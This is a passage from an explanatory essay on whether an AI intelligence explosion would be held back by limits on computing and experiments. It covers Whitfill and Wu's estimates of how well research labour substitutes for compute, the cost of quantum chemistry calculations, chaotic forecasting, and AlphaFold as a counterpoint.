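An explosion looks more likely in Tadepalli's estimate, occurring in 49% of the simulations, but the model leaves out the computing that researchers need for training and experiments. The main uncertainty is how quickly software improvements reduce the computing needed for tasks AI can already do.

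### Can research labour replace computing power?

If AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder, better software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024.

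The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops further gains. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from how much the firms changed their mix of labour and computing when computing became cheaper relative to wages.

| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
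|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | Labour can replace it |
| Experiments nearly as large as the best models | −0.10, effectively zero | Labour cannot replace them |

The results differ because computing became much cheaper while the largest models grew even faster, so an experiment at the frontier became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and because they lacked data on research computing, they assumed it was always a third of each firm's training compute. The estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 computing went into final runs suggests that research used about nine times as much as training. A different ratio would affect the results little if it stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the result for large experiments could be badly wrong.

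A physics breakthrough would change this dispute, because the extra computing power could run both more AI researchers and more experiments. Suppose both rose a thousandfold and AI did nearly all the research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, total research effort would then also rise a thousandfold. Progress would speed up by less than that if researchers working in parallel duplicated one another's work. For example, if the rate of progress grew with the square root of effort, progress would be about 32 times as fast.

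Much of that gain would disappear if experiments had to grow along with the largest models. A developer that also made its main training runs a thousand times larger could do no more near-full-size experiments than before. To get the most from the jump for research, the developer would have to keep its models smaller than the new hardware allowed.

### What computing cannot find out

Many questions an advanced AI might work on are about the physical world, where a calculation may take too long or lack the necessary facts. Quantum chemistry has both problems. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in ordinary materials, so in principle a computer could predict a material's properties without an experiment. But each electron's behaviour depends on all the others, so a full description needs a number for every combination of their positions. On a grid with ten points in each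 direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. Describing 28 electrons therefore takes 1,000^28 (10^84) numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Researchers therefore use approximations. Density functional theory replaces the separate electrons with their overall density. The GW method is more accurate because it models the interactions between electrons in more detail, but it takes longer.

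| Method | How the work grows with N electrons | Effect of a millionfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solution on this grid | 1,000^N | Two more electrons |
| GW | N^4 | 32 times as many electrons |
| Simple density functional theory | N^3 | 100 times as many electrons |

Larger calculations are not necessarily more accurate. The simplest form of density functional theory often gets a semiconductor's band gap, the range of energies its electrons cannot have, wrong by a factor of two. GW, a more demanding method, can still be wrong by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Extra computing reduces these errors only if it makes a better approximation practical or helps someone find one. A quantum computer might avoid some of the difficulty, but it would still need an accurate description of the material, and only measurement can show which impurities a real crystal contains.

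Missing facts matter even more in systems where small differences grow. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the weather as an example. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by about twenty days. More computing power with the same measurements would add much less.

People usually reply by citing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Calculating how a protein folds from the forces between its atoms can take an enormous amount of computing. AlphaFold instead learned patterns from proteins with known shapes, and it often predicts the shapes of other proteins accurately without simulating the folding. An AI might find similar shortcuts for electrons in materials, and chemists who call a problem impossible may only mean that their present methods are too slow.

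AlphaFold also had advantages that may not apply to other problems, such as designing new molecules from scratch. Laboratories had spent decades measuring the protein structures it learned from, and it uses the sequences of related proteins, which evolution had already tested. Proteins in living things are probably among the easier cases, because one that took too long to fold would be useless to a cell.

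Even a correct protein sequence may not be enough to predict whether the protein will work. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's paper, a laboratory researcher described changing a gene so that cells would make its protein faster. The protein had the same sequence, but the cells made it so quickly that its parts interfered with one another as they folded, and it did not work.
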